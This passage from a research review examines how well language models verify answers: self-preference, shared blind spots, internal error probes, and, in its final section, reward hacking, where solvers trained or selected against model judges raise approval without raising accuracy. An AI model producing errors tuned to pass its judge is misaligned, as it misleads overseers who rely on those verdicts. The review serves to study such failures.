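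MirageCheck's gain doesn't come from strictness alone, because randomly rejecting as many answers as it did made the verdicts less accurate. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain either. MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, but a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts accepted 76% of wrong answers in a comparison where MirageCheck accepted 56%.

MirageCheck helped least on the hardest questions. On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions that the models usually got wrong, false acceptance fell from 76% to 42%. But balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, stayed at about 52%, where chance is 50%. The verifiers became stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A narrow question helps only if the model can answer it, and on a hard scan the model may misread the narrow detail as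 well.

### Feeding the verdict back to the solver

A wrong verdict does more damage when the solver acts on it. Jin and colleagues ran a five-turn loop in which a fresh session of the model, acting as verifier, judged the current answer, and the solver answered again after seeing the verdict and its explanation. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

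The models' average accuracy fell from 41.2% on their first answers to 38.6% by the end of the five turns. Replacing ordinary verification with MirageCheck prevented this drop, but accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost no better than on the first answers.

MirageCheck also reduced the share of initially wrong answers that were approved at least once during the loop, from 87.7% to 42.7%. This share can't fall as checks are added, so the 87.7% isn't directly comparable with the 71% for a single verdict. The comparison between the two methods is fair because both had five chances to approve a mistake. But for MedGemma, which had the largest own-error odds ratio, MirageCheck increased these approvals on three of the five datasets.

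### Verifiers from the same family and from others

Lu and colleagues covered far more models and subjects but had less control over whose errors each verifier judged. They tested 37 open models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on problems from nine benchmarks that include mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. Their main analysis used 21 of these models as verifiers, all of which had received further training after the initial training on text. Each verifier judged answers from the same set of solvers, and they averaged the results separately for the verifier's own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

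Verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. Better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

One explanation is that related models produce similar solutions. Lu and colleagues converted 12 models' written solutions into vectors representing their meaning, and measured how close each solver's solutions were to each verifier's. The closer they were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. This held both within and between model families, so family may matter mainly because related models reason alike.

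Their other explanation is that some solvers have already checked their work. The researchers searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also the families that gained almost nothing from verifying themselves. If a model catches the errors it can while solving a problem, a further check by the same model adds little, just as repeated checks by one verifier add little.

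This account fits the pattern across four families, but Lu and colleagues did not test it by switching the self-checking off. They compared Qwen models before and after training to reason at length. In both generations, this training raised false acceptance and lowered the gain when a model checked itself. It also made the models better at verifying answers from other families. The Qwen3 models improved most at this, and their accuracy as solvers rose by 35 points.

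Some of the difference between self-verification and cross-family verification comes from how much gain is possible. Gain can't exceed the share of answers that the solver gets wrong, so a model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points by checking itself. When it checks other families, the solvers include much weaker models with far more room for improvement. Strong models' errors may also be harder for anyone to spot, which could explain why a strong model accepts many of its own mistakes.

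The regression in the medical study removes this second problem by including a term for how convincing each author's errors are, which Lu and colleagues' averages don't adjust for. Together, the two studies provide stronger evidence than either does alone, because the medical study isolates the effect of judging one's own work in a single domain and Lu and colleagues' larger study finds a similar pattern in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Most of the benchmarks use questions with short final answers that a program can mark, so neither study covers long pieces of work such as reports or large programs.

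### How much self-preference is deserved

Before these experiments, most research on the question tested whether judges prefer their own text when they compare two responses. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good, and that models better at recognising their own writing showed a stronger preference for it. This suggested that a model favours a text because it recognises it as its own.

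However, a model that writes better answers than other models should prefer its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated deserved from undeserved preference by using problems with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven judges compared their own responses with those of seven other models. They saw each pair in both orders, because judges often favour whichever response comes first, and the analysis focused on pairs in which exactly one response was correct.

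The judges' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. When the two strongest judges chose their own answer to a mathematics problem in such a pair, they were right 95–97% of the time, compared with 81–89% on the programming and knowledge questions.

The pattern reverses when the judge is wrong and the other model is right, which are the cases that matter for finding errors. In these cases the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on general knowledge. Weaker judges did so less often. An average over all problems hides this difference because strong judges make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes are rare.

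A model that chooses its own wrong answer isn't necessarily favouring itself. When Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's, most of the apparent self-preference in earlier studies disappeared. On news summaries, the kind of text used in the 2024 study, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's.

The remaining extra preference for the judge's own wrong answers varies by model and subject. On general-knowledge questions, it grew steadily with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 3 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter model to 19 in the 72-billion one, and it was 23 points in Llama-3.3-70B. These figures rest on few cases because large models make few mistakes (the largest Qwen model gave 50 wrong answers). The Llama models showed no such preference in mathematics. Still, the general-knowledge figures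 are similar to the 6 to 36 points by which the medical models favoured their own wrong answers, so the two studies conflict less than their main results suggest.

The results were noisier but still held when Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The judge's opinion of the answer can't explain the difference in those comparisons, so some judges must also respond to the wording or the reasoning.

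Tests on newer models give mixed results. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared how ten judges scored their own work and other models' work. Before any correction for quality, three of them, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored their own work significantly higher, while Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored theirs significantly lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared with controls.

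The conclusion can also depend on the measure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a judge called Terra had the most negative bias of any judge when bias was measured by scores, yet it ranked its own answers above 93.7% of its competitors' answers. Without an answer key, such a ranking could reflect either bias or good answers.

Reasoning before the verdict may reduce a judge's undeserved preference for its own answers. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced this preference for every judge on the mathematics and knowledge questions, and that models trained to reason at length did best. Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent once they applied their control, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more when they reasoned first. Reasoning probably helps a judge that can reach the right answer with more effort, but it can also lead a judge back to its original mistake.

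### The same error in a user's message

So far, inability explains much of what looks like self-preference, but there is also evidence that models miss errors they are able to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave models the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. A model that corrects the error only when it is in the user's message has the knowledge needed to correct it in its own reply.

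The errors ranged from a wrong sum of two small numbers to flawed steps in long solutions. Tsui calls the shortfall the Self-Correction Blind Spot and measures it as one minus the ratio of the two success rates. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in user messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies has a shortfall of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had shortfalls of 52.5% and 41.4%. The measure concerns a single model within one conversation, so it does not capture a shared blind spot in the sense used so far.

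The cause appears to be training data. In typical collections of conversations used to train chat models, at least half the examples contain no phrase that introduces a correction. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contains between 30 and 170 such phrases. When Tsui trained one Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, its shortfall fell by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the shortfall by 89% on average, without any training. Reasoning models had little or no shortfall.

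These errors were planted, however, and mostly came from other sources. Tsui also tested mistakes the models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, but it is small and close to the 8% of errors that the medical models corrected when they started afresh. Although planted errors show that models fail to use knowledge they have, missing ability seems to be the larger obstacle with the errors they make themselves.

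The shortfall also matters less for a separate verifier than for a model that revises its own reply, because a verifier in a fresh session receives the answer in a user's message, where models correct more errors. But a new session does not remove the preference for the model's own errors, which persisted in the medical experiment even though it used fresh sessions and hid the author's identity.

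### Errors that a model registers but doesn't report

Other studies examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier, on these activations to predict whether an answer is right. They score the probe by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

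By this measure, models hold more information about their errors than they express. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe scored 0.95, while the models' stated confidence was almost as high in wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as in correct ones (4.87). In nine models with up to 72 billion parameters, a probe could find more information about errors in the activations than a detector could find in the text.

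The probe already scored 0.79 at the first step of a solution, before any error had appeared in the text, so it can't have been detecting a mistake at that point. It may have been detecting that the problem was hard for the model, which is useful but doesn't show where a particular solution goes wrong. Attempts to use the signal for repair failed. Replacing activations from a wrong solution with those from a correct one made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero.

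Asking a model directly whether its response is true works better than reading its stated confidence. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a probe scored 0.85 on one set of questions, while the model's own answer when asked whether its response was true scored 0.74. In that case, the probe did detect information missing from the model's answer, but the gap was moderate.

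Planted errors are again easier to detect than natural ones. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes on five models scored above 0.98 at detecting errors the researchers had inserted into the context. The probe's score didn't predict whether the error would reach the final answer, and having the model reason step by step didn't help. Accuracy on the corrupted problems fell to 1.2%, although the probe worked as well as before. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found a related failure in an artificial task where the model had to report one value out of many. When the model gave a wrong value, a probe recovered the correct one 74% of the time.

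Internal signals may also show which errors a model can fix. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) asked models to judge their answers and then let them revise. The models changed 97% of the wrong answers they had rejected, compared with 27% of those they had endorsed. An internal signal could predict which revisions would succeed, but the models' stated confidence and the probabilities they assigned to their answers could not.

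To give a verdict, a model must also turn what it registers into a yes or a no, and some models haven't learned to do this. *Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?* tested models from several families, many not yet trained to follow instructions, on competition mathematics, beginning with 51 problems that the smallest model never solved. Every model tested showed an internal difference between correct and corrupted solutions, but the yes-or-no verdicts of the untuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models were nearly worthless. After five minutes of training on 1,000 example verdicts, the Llama model gave useful ones. The corrupted solutions were artificial, so this training may help less with errors that a model makes itself. The smallest model still couldn't solve the hard problems, whatever it registered about solutions written by others.

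## How checking degrades as problems get harder

In experiments, verifiers begin to reject correct work on problems they can still often solve, and their chance of catching a wrong answer depends heavily on which model wrote it. A developer therefore can't easily work out which verdicts to trust from a verifier's competence frontier alone.

### Fifteen models on twelve benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues made the broadest measurements, using 15 models as both solvers and verifiers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, college-level knowledge, and logical and scientific reasoning. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average pass rate of all 15 models. Without seeing a reference answer, each verifier judged up to eight of each solver's answers to each problem, half of them correct where possible.

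As problems got harder, verifiers rejected more of the correct answers. This held in all three subject areas and across model families. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend.

Zhou and colleagues trace the false rejections to the reasoning verifiers write before giving a verdict. A verifier often solves the problem itself and compares its solution with the answer it is judging. If its own solution is wrong, a correct answer won't match it. To measure how often this happens, the researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini the answer key and had it look for mistakes in the solutions GPT-4o wrote when it falsely rejected an answer. The share of false rejections with such a mistake increased as problems got harder, reaching 39.1% on hard problems. Mistakes in the verifier's own solution are therefore a major cause of false rejections, but probably not the only one.

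The same mechanism may explain why false acceptances didn't rise correspondingly. Suppose a verifier accepts only answers that match its own solution, as in commit-first judging. The table shows the effect of lowering the verifier's pass rate, assuming its wrong answers match the solver's 20% of the time. The last column gives balanced accuracy.

| Verifier's pass rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
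|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 2% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 46% |

From the first row to the last, the verifier's accuracy falls by 80 points on correct answers but only 16 on wrong ones. It still rejects most errors because two wrong answers seldom match, so a developer who measured only the false acceptance rate might conclude that the verifier still worked.

Balanced accuracy falls below 50%, the level of chance, when a match makes an answer less likely to be correct, which happens here at pass rates below about 17%. With three options, for example, a verifier that always picks a wrong one rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. Zhou and colleagues observed below-chance accuracy on hard reasoning questions with few options, but not in mathematics or on ten-option knowledge questions, where wrong answers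 coincide less often.

The finding that difficulty leaves error detection unchanged may not apply to verifiers that reason at length, as many current ones do. Two Qwen3 models tested with extended reasoning switched on became worse at rejecting wrong answers as problems got harder. Some of this decline could come from the mix of solvers, since most wrong answers to easy problems come from weak solvers, while hard problems bring in more errors from strong ones.

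### Stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch

To isolate the solver's influence, Zhou and colleagues compared how often verifiers caught each solver's errors, using only problems that every solver had answered wrongly at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Almost every verifier, whatever its family, caught fewer errors from stronger solvers, though the two Qwen models may well share some mistakes, which could explain part of this gap.

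Errors change as solvers improve. A separate model searched 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic calculation mistakes and missing final answers, and found fewer of these in better solvers' work. A strong solver is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the verifier has no contradiction to notice.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) had earlier found an effect in the same direction. When one model verified another's answers, the benefit increased as the verifier became more capable and decreased as the solver did.

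A developer who upgrades the solver but keeps the same verifier should expect the verifier to contribute less. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the weaker model's errors.

Strong verifiers can miss errors even on easy problems. *SIEVE* (Kim, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to check six small models' answers to grade-school mathematics problems. It accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from the Gemma models. The problems are so easy that lack of ability probably doesn't explain this. But a model that solves nearly everything leaves few wrong answers to check, so the percentage may rest on a small number of cases, perhaps including some ambiguous problems. When the small models checked their own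 answers instead, none improved, and Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell by 15.5 points.

Zhou and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracies as verifiers differed by about ten points. A verifier that can solve a problem may therefore still accept a well-argued wrong answer to it.

### A slope, with a weak signal at the bottom

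Averaged over all problems, a verifier's balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with its own pass rate on the problems. The relationship was much weaker on hard problems, which the 15 models solved 10–30% of the time on average. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. On hard problems in the other two subject areas, better solvers were no better at verifying.

Verification gets worse gradually as problems get harder. On mathematics problems with an average pass rate of 40–50%, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and verified with a balanced accuracy of 75%, while a model that solved about half of them reached 70%. On harder problems, with an average pass rate of 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both verified with a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Zhou and colleagues infer that a verifier must already be fairly good at solving problems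 before further solving ability helps.

Checking gets worse gradually, and the decline starts well before problems become too hard for the verifier to solve. The best verifiers could still solve more than half of the problems on which their advantage disappeared. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as verifier also made little difference on the easiest and hardest problems. Both verifiers improved accuracy by ten percentage points or less on these, because few answers to the easy problems needed fixing and neither verifier could fix the answers to the hard ones.

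Testing a verifier beyond its own ability requires problems that it never solves. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* (2026) used 51 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, on which a small Qwen model had given no correct answer in 1,024 attempts. Its pass rate on them was therefore almost certainly below 1%. The model was expected to recognise valid reasoning better than it could produce it, but it failed every criterion set in advance. Later probes found that it responded to corrupted steps in a solution, and that models trained to follow instructions gave verdicts about five times as discriminating. Some ability to check therefore remains on problems a model cannot solve, but in this small model it was too weak to support the training method that the study was meant to justify.

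Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), uses "cliff" for a different gap, between the problems a model solves at least once and those on which it can pick out its correct answer. GPT-5.4-mini attempted 86 AIME problems eight times each and solved 54.7% of them at least once. When choosing among its own answers, it picked a correct one on 41.9% of all 86. Jain calculates that choosing achieved 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies a single-attempt accuracy of about 35%. Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of its possible improvement.

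Problems that a model solves once or twice in eight attempts are near the limit of its ability, so it often can't recognise the correct answer by solving the problem again. Majority voting didn't help. The better of the two solvers had the larger gap, and Jain concludes from this that the gap widens as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend. A stronger verifier from another family raised the share of correct choices by 3.5 percentage points (three problems), and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 (two problems). The directions of these effects are consistent with the results of Zhou and colleagues, but their sizes are very uncertain.

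Training a model to solve harder problems may not improve its checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models, one to solve mathematics problems and one to judge its own solutions to them. All the models then judged solutions written by another model.

| Model | Accuracy as verifier before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
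|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Judging was clearly a separate skill that the two smaller models had to be trained in, but training the largest model to solve problems improved its judging almost as much as training it to judge. The training data left out every problem on which all of the model's attempts were wrong, because such problems were usually beyond its ability and it learned little from them. The gains therefore show that models can learn to check better on problems within their ability, but not whether they can learn to check harder problems than before.

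### Questions the judge cannot answer

If a verifier fails because it lacks the solution, supplying the solution should fix the problem. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 questions, 160 of them on business and finance. Six models answered the questions, and analysts with finance degrees labelled the answers correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges. The researchers knew from the labels which questions each judge had answered correctly itself.

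In one test, each judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response. It saw each pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if its choice changed with the order. The judge had either no reference answer, one it had written itself, or one written by a human expert. The table shows the judges' agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

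| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Without a reference, agreement was about half as high on questions the judge had answered incorrectly as on those it had answered correctly, though still better than chance. The questions a judge gets wrong also tend to be harder, so the gap alone doesn't prove that lacking the correct answer caused it. The last column, where the judges had a correct reference, is better evidence. Both judges did nearly as well there on the questions they had failed as on the others, so the comparison itself was within their ability.

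Writing a reference answer first helped judges on questions they could answer. On questions they had failed, it lowered agreement for all five judges, although each decrease was within the margin of error. Asking a judge to solve the problem first is therefore useful when it can solve the problem, but may do harm when it can't. A developer who looked only at GPT-4o's average, which rose from 0.47 to 0.64, would miss this possible harm.

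A correct reference can also make up for using a weaker judge. When judges graded one response at a time, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the analysts more often with a human reference (0.63) than GPT-4o did with its own reference (0.52). In the paired test, GPT-4o agreed more often (0.64 to 0.56).

A reference's correctness mattered more than whether a human had written it. GPT-4o references that people had confirmed as correct worked about as well as human ones. When Krumdick and colleagues altered references to make them wrong, agreement was lower than with no reference. Wrong references can easily occur in practice. Of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot benchmark, 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

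### Proofs that the verifier could not have written

There is also evidence that verification holds up better than solving on very hard problems. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent mathematical olympiad problems, most of which require a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions step by step, and human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. The three models then judged their own solutions. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues suggest that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the solvers they check.

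*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) reports that models were often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks, across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. They accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and overlooked small errors in almost correct solutions. Explicit grading criteria improved their accuracy.

Part of this conflict comes from the measure. A verifier that accepts every step agrees with the experts whenever a step is right, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. To beat the solve rate, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. Across the whole Hard2Verify dataset, 58% of the steps are right. A verifier that accepts 95% of the right steps and 70% of the wrong ones judges 68% of all steps correctly, ten points above the solve rate, although it misses most of the errors.

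The comparison also depends on task difficulty. A verification accuracy of 80% is higher than a solve rate of 58% but lower than one of 90%. Harder tasks can therefore make checking look easier than solving even when the verifier has not improved. The two results are compatible if the models solve most of the problems in the benchmarks used in *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*.

Scoring each step separately adds to the verifier's advantage over the solver. Pandit and colleagues count every step that builds on a mistake as wrong, so one early mistake can make many of the solver's steps wrong, while a verifier that finds it can judge all of those steps correctly. Finding the first wrong step is much harder than judging each step. When asked to name it directly, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 71%, compared with 87% for judging steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 52%, compared with 83%. Both did better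 when the researchers derived the first error from the models' verdicts on every step, but GPT-5 still reached only 77% and Gemini 66%.

These effects don't explain the whole result. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 90% on whole solutions, which count as correct only if every step is correct. That is far above the 65% that Zhou and colleagues found on hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 is a much stronger solver than any of their models, and a verifier can check a written proof line by line even if it couldn't have found the proof itself.

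Weaker verifiers did far worse, and their errors were mostly in one direction. The rates below are calculated from the balanced accuracy and harmonic mean that Pandit and colleagues report for each verifier, and they cover solutions from all three solvers.

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% |
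| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% |

Verifiers grading proofs too hard for them accept almost everything here, whereas on hard problems with short final answers they reject correct work. One reason may be that a proof has no final answer to compare with the verifier's own, so a verifier that can't construct the proof finds nothing to contradict it. The other is that all three solvers are strong. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 15% of the wrong steps. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, it rejected a similar share, 17%, of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers.

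In one of the accepted errors, Claude Sonnet 4 split an olympiad problem into two cases, one where a certain whole number was odd and one where it was even, but covered only the odd case. The human graders noticed the gap, but Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open verifiers, accepted the step.

The solver's strength seems to have mattered more here than whether a model was judging its own work. All three models, including Claude, found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. In the medical experiment, by contrast, every model was more lenient with its own errors. Gemini did catch fewer errors in its own solutions than in the others', but GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch.

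Longer reasoning improved verification. gpt-oss-120B's score, the harmonic mean of the share of right steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected, rose from 61% at low reasoning effort to 75% at high effort. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 judgements did not improve the results of the smaller gpt-oss-20B at low effort, as one would expect if its verdicts on the same step are strongly correlated. The point at which checking fails therefore depends on how long the verifier reasons as well as on which model is used.

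### Puzzles, products and facts

Lu and colleagues compared nine tasks and found that those that were easier to solve were generally also easier to verify. Four were easier to verify than their difficulty would suggest: grade-school mathematics, AIME problems, Sudoku, and 3SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for an assignment of true and false values that satisfies a list of conditions. These four also produced larger verifier gains than matrix multiplication, common-sense questions and tests of specialist knowledge.

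Solutions to the two puzzles are quick to check. No single quick method of checking works for every mathematics problem, but a verifier can often substitute the answer back into the problem or recompute one doubtful step.

When other models did the checking, verifier gain was larger on tasks that were easier to solve, even though harder tasks leave more room for gain. AIME was an exception, possibly because some models' training data included similar problems. When models checked their own work, the gain had no clear relation to difficulty.

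Verifiers had little advantage on factual recall in this comparison, but newer results on widely used models suggest that the advantage can be large for facts a model has only partly learned. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which appear in very different amounts of text. As in the experiment with invented facts, the models became able to confirm an answer at lower coverage than they needed to give it.

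For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time when the researchers proposed it, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about such a score and one of them is right, the model, asked about each claim separately, would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases and only the wrong one in about 2%. In the rest, it would accept both or neither.

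The researchers supplied the wrong scores, however, and a solver's own wrong answers may be harder to reject. In another test, they asked models whether a particular song had held a particular place in the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly US singles chart, in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that place in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten, especially when the song was only one week off. As with strong solvers' errors in mathematics, a wrong answer is harder to catch when it is close to the truth.

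More reasoning made little difference to these results, unlike with the olympiad proofs. A verifier can work out a missing step in an argument, but it can't deduce the score of a game it doesn't remember. Some models can signal that they don't know a fact. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, declined to answer most questions about the less-covered facts. But when Davidson and colleagues asked it to verify an answer to the same kind of question, it gave a verdict.

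## What happens when models are trained or selected against a judge

A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers is more likely to let an error through when the solver submits many attempts per problem instead of one. If the solver can't solve a problem and submits 16 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. With 96 attempts, it is over 99%. A developer who keeps whatever passes will end up with wrong answers to most such problems. Training can do more damage than selection, because it makes the solver produce the accepted kind of error more often.

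*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the work's true quality, a bias toward certain features, and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term while true quality stays level or falls. The score still rises, so detecting it requires a measure of quality not used in the judging or the training.

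### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own judgments. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems, then judged them without a reference answer. When it accepted one answer to a problem and rejected another, training made the accepted one more likely. The model had to write its answers in a short fixed format with extended reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou then checked its answers to 1,319 test problems against a hidden answer key.

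Over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% on average, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Keeping only the accepted answers would have raised accuracy by about seven percentage points before training, but by about one afterwards. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same data and training method, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's acceptance rate barely moved. The earlier rise in acceptance therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval.

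Other judges, which the solver had never trained against, were also more likely to accept the new errors. The table shows one of the three runs. The last two columns give each judge's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its rate for wrong ones, which is zero for a judge that can't tell them apart.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Difference between correct and wrong before | After |
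|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 31 points | 6 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 38 points | 17 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 27 points | 8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 21 points | 5 points |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% | 31 points | 9 points |

The unanimous panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone. It accepted 65% of wrong answers on average over the three runs, and the run in the table was the most favourable to it. Training created much of the judges' agreement on wrong answers. The panel newly accepted 255 wrong answers, and in 117 of these cases none of the three judges had accepted the solver's answer before training.

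Putting the panel into the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger judge that had no part in the reward rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy didn't change. A solver trained against several judges is rewarded for errors that all of them accept, and other judges seem likely to accept those errors too.

With Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge, Zhou found significant inflation in three of five runs and none in the other two. The inflation was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which at first accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, so training had fewer accepted errors to reinforce.

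Commit-first judging, which cut the judge's acceptance of these errors from 72% to 1.2%, also worked as a training reward. When the judge had to solve each problem without seeing the solver's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented inflated scores but left the solver's accuracy about the same. Conditions were close to ideal because the judge could solve nearly all of the problems when it worked them out.

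### How much depended on suppressed reasoning

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the solver's accuracy has a simple formula:

gap = (share of wrong answers × false acceptance rate) − (share of correct answers × false rejection rate)

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning, which raised that share to about 80% and allowed a gap of 74 percentage points after training. When the same model reasoned normally, it solved 84% of the problems in an altered version of the test, and the gap after training was only 9 points.

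Much of this improvement came from there being far fewer wrong answers to accept, and the judge still accepted 54% of those that remained. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a judge would catch the errors that matter. On harder tasks, a solver can reason normally and still be wrong most of the time.

Zhou tested this case with programming problems and no training. Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent contest problems, and judged them itself. For a program chosen at random, the judge's approval rate was 20 points higher than the pass rate on hidden tests. When the judge's verdicts were used to choose one of the 16, the gap was 59 points. The judge approved about 88% of the selected programs, but only 29% passed the hidden tests, compared with 27% without selection.

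Larger judges reduced the gap but did not close it. Qwen3-8B had a 38-point gap on the same programs, which commit-first judging lowered to 23. For the 1.7B model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, commit-first judging increased the gap from 59 to 64 points. The gap also depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. With a strict instruction, a Llama judge accepted fewer of its selected programs than passed the tests, but with a lenient one its gap was 72 points.

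### Selecting programs with a standard judge

Gozel ran a similar test with newer models and an ordinary development tool. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to small Python tasks, eight at a time for twelve rounds, and the two highest-scoring programs became the starting point for the next round. Half of each score came from unit tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the programs through the evaluation library DeepEval with the settings its documentation recommends. Hidden tests, which did not affect the selection, measured whether the programs worked. Gozel counted a program as a false success if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests.

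The experiment covered four tasks with two runs each. On two, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote correct programs from the first round, so there were no errors to select. The table shows the other two.

| Task | Judging | False successes among 96 programs | Hidden checks passed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | Standard | 90 and 93 | 67% in both runs |
| Merging intervals | Commit-first | 0 and 0 | 100% in both runs |
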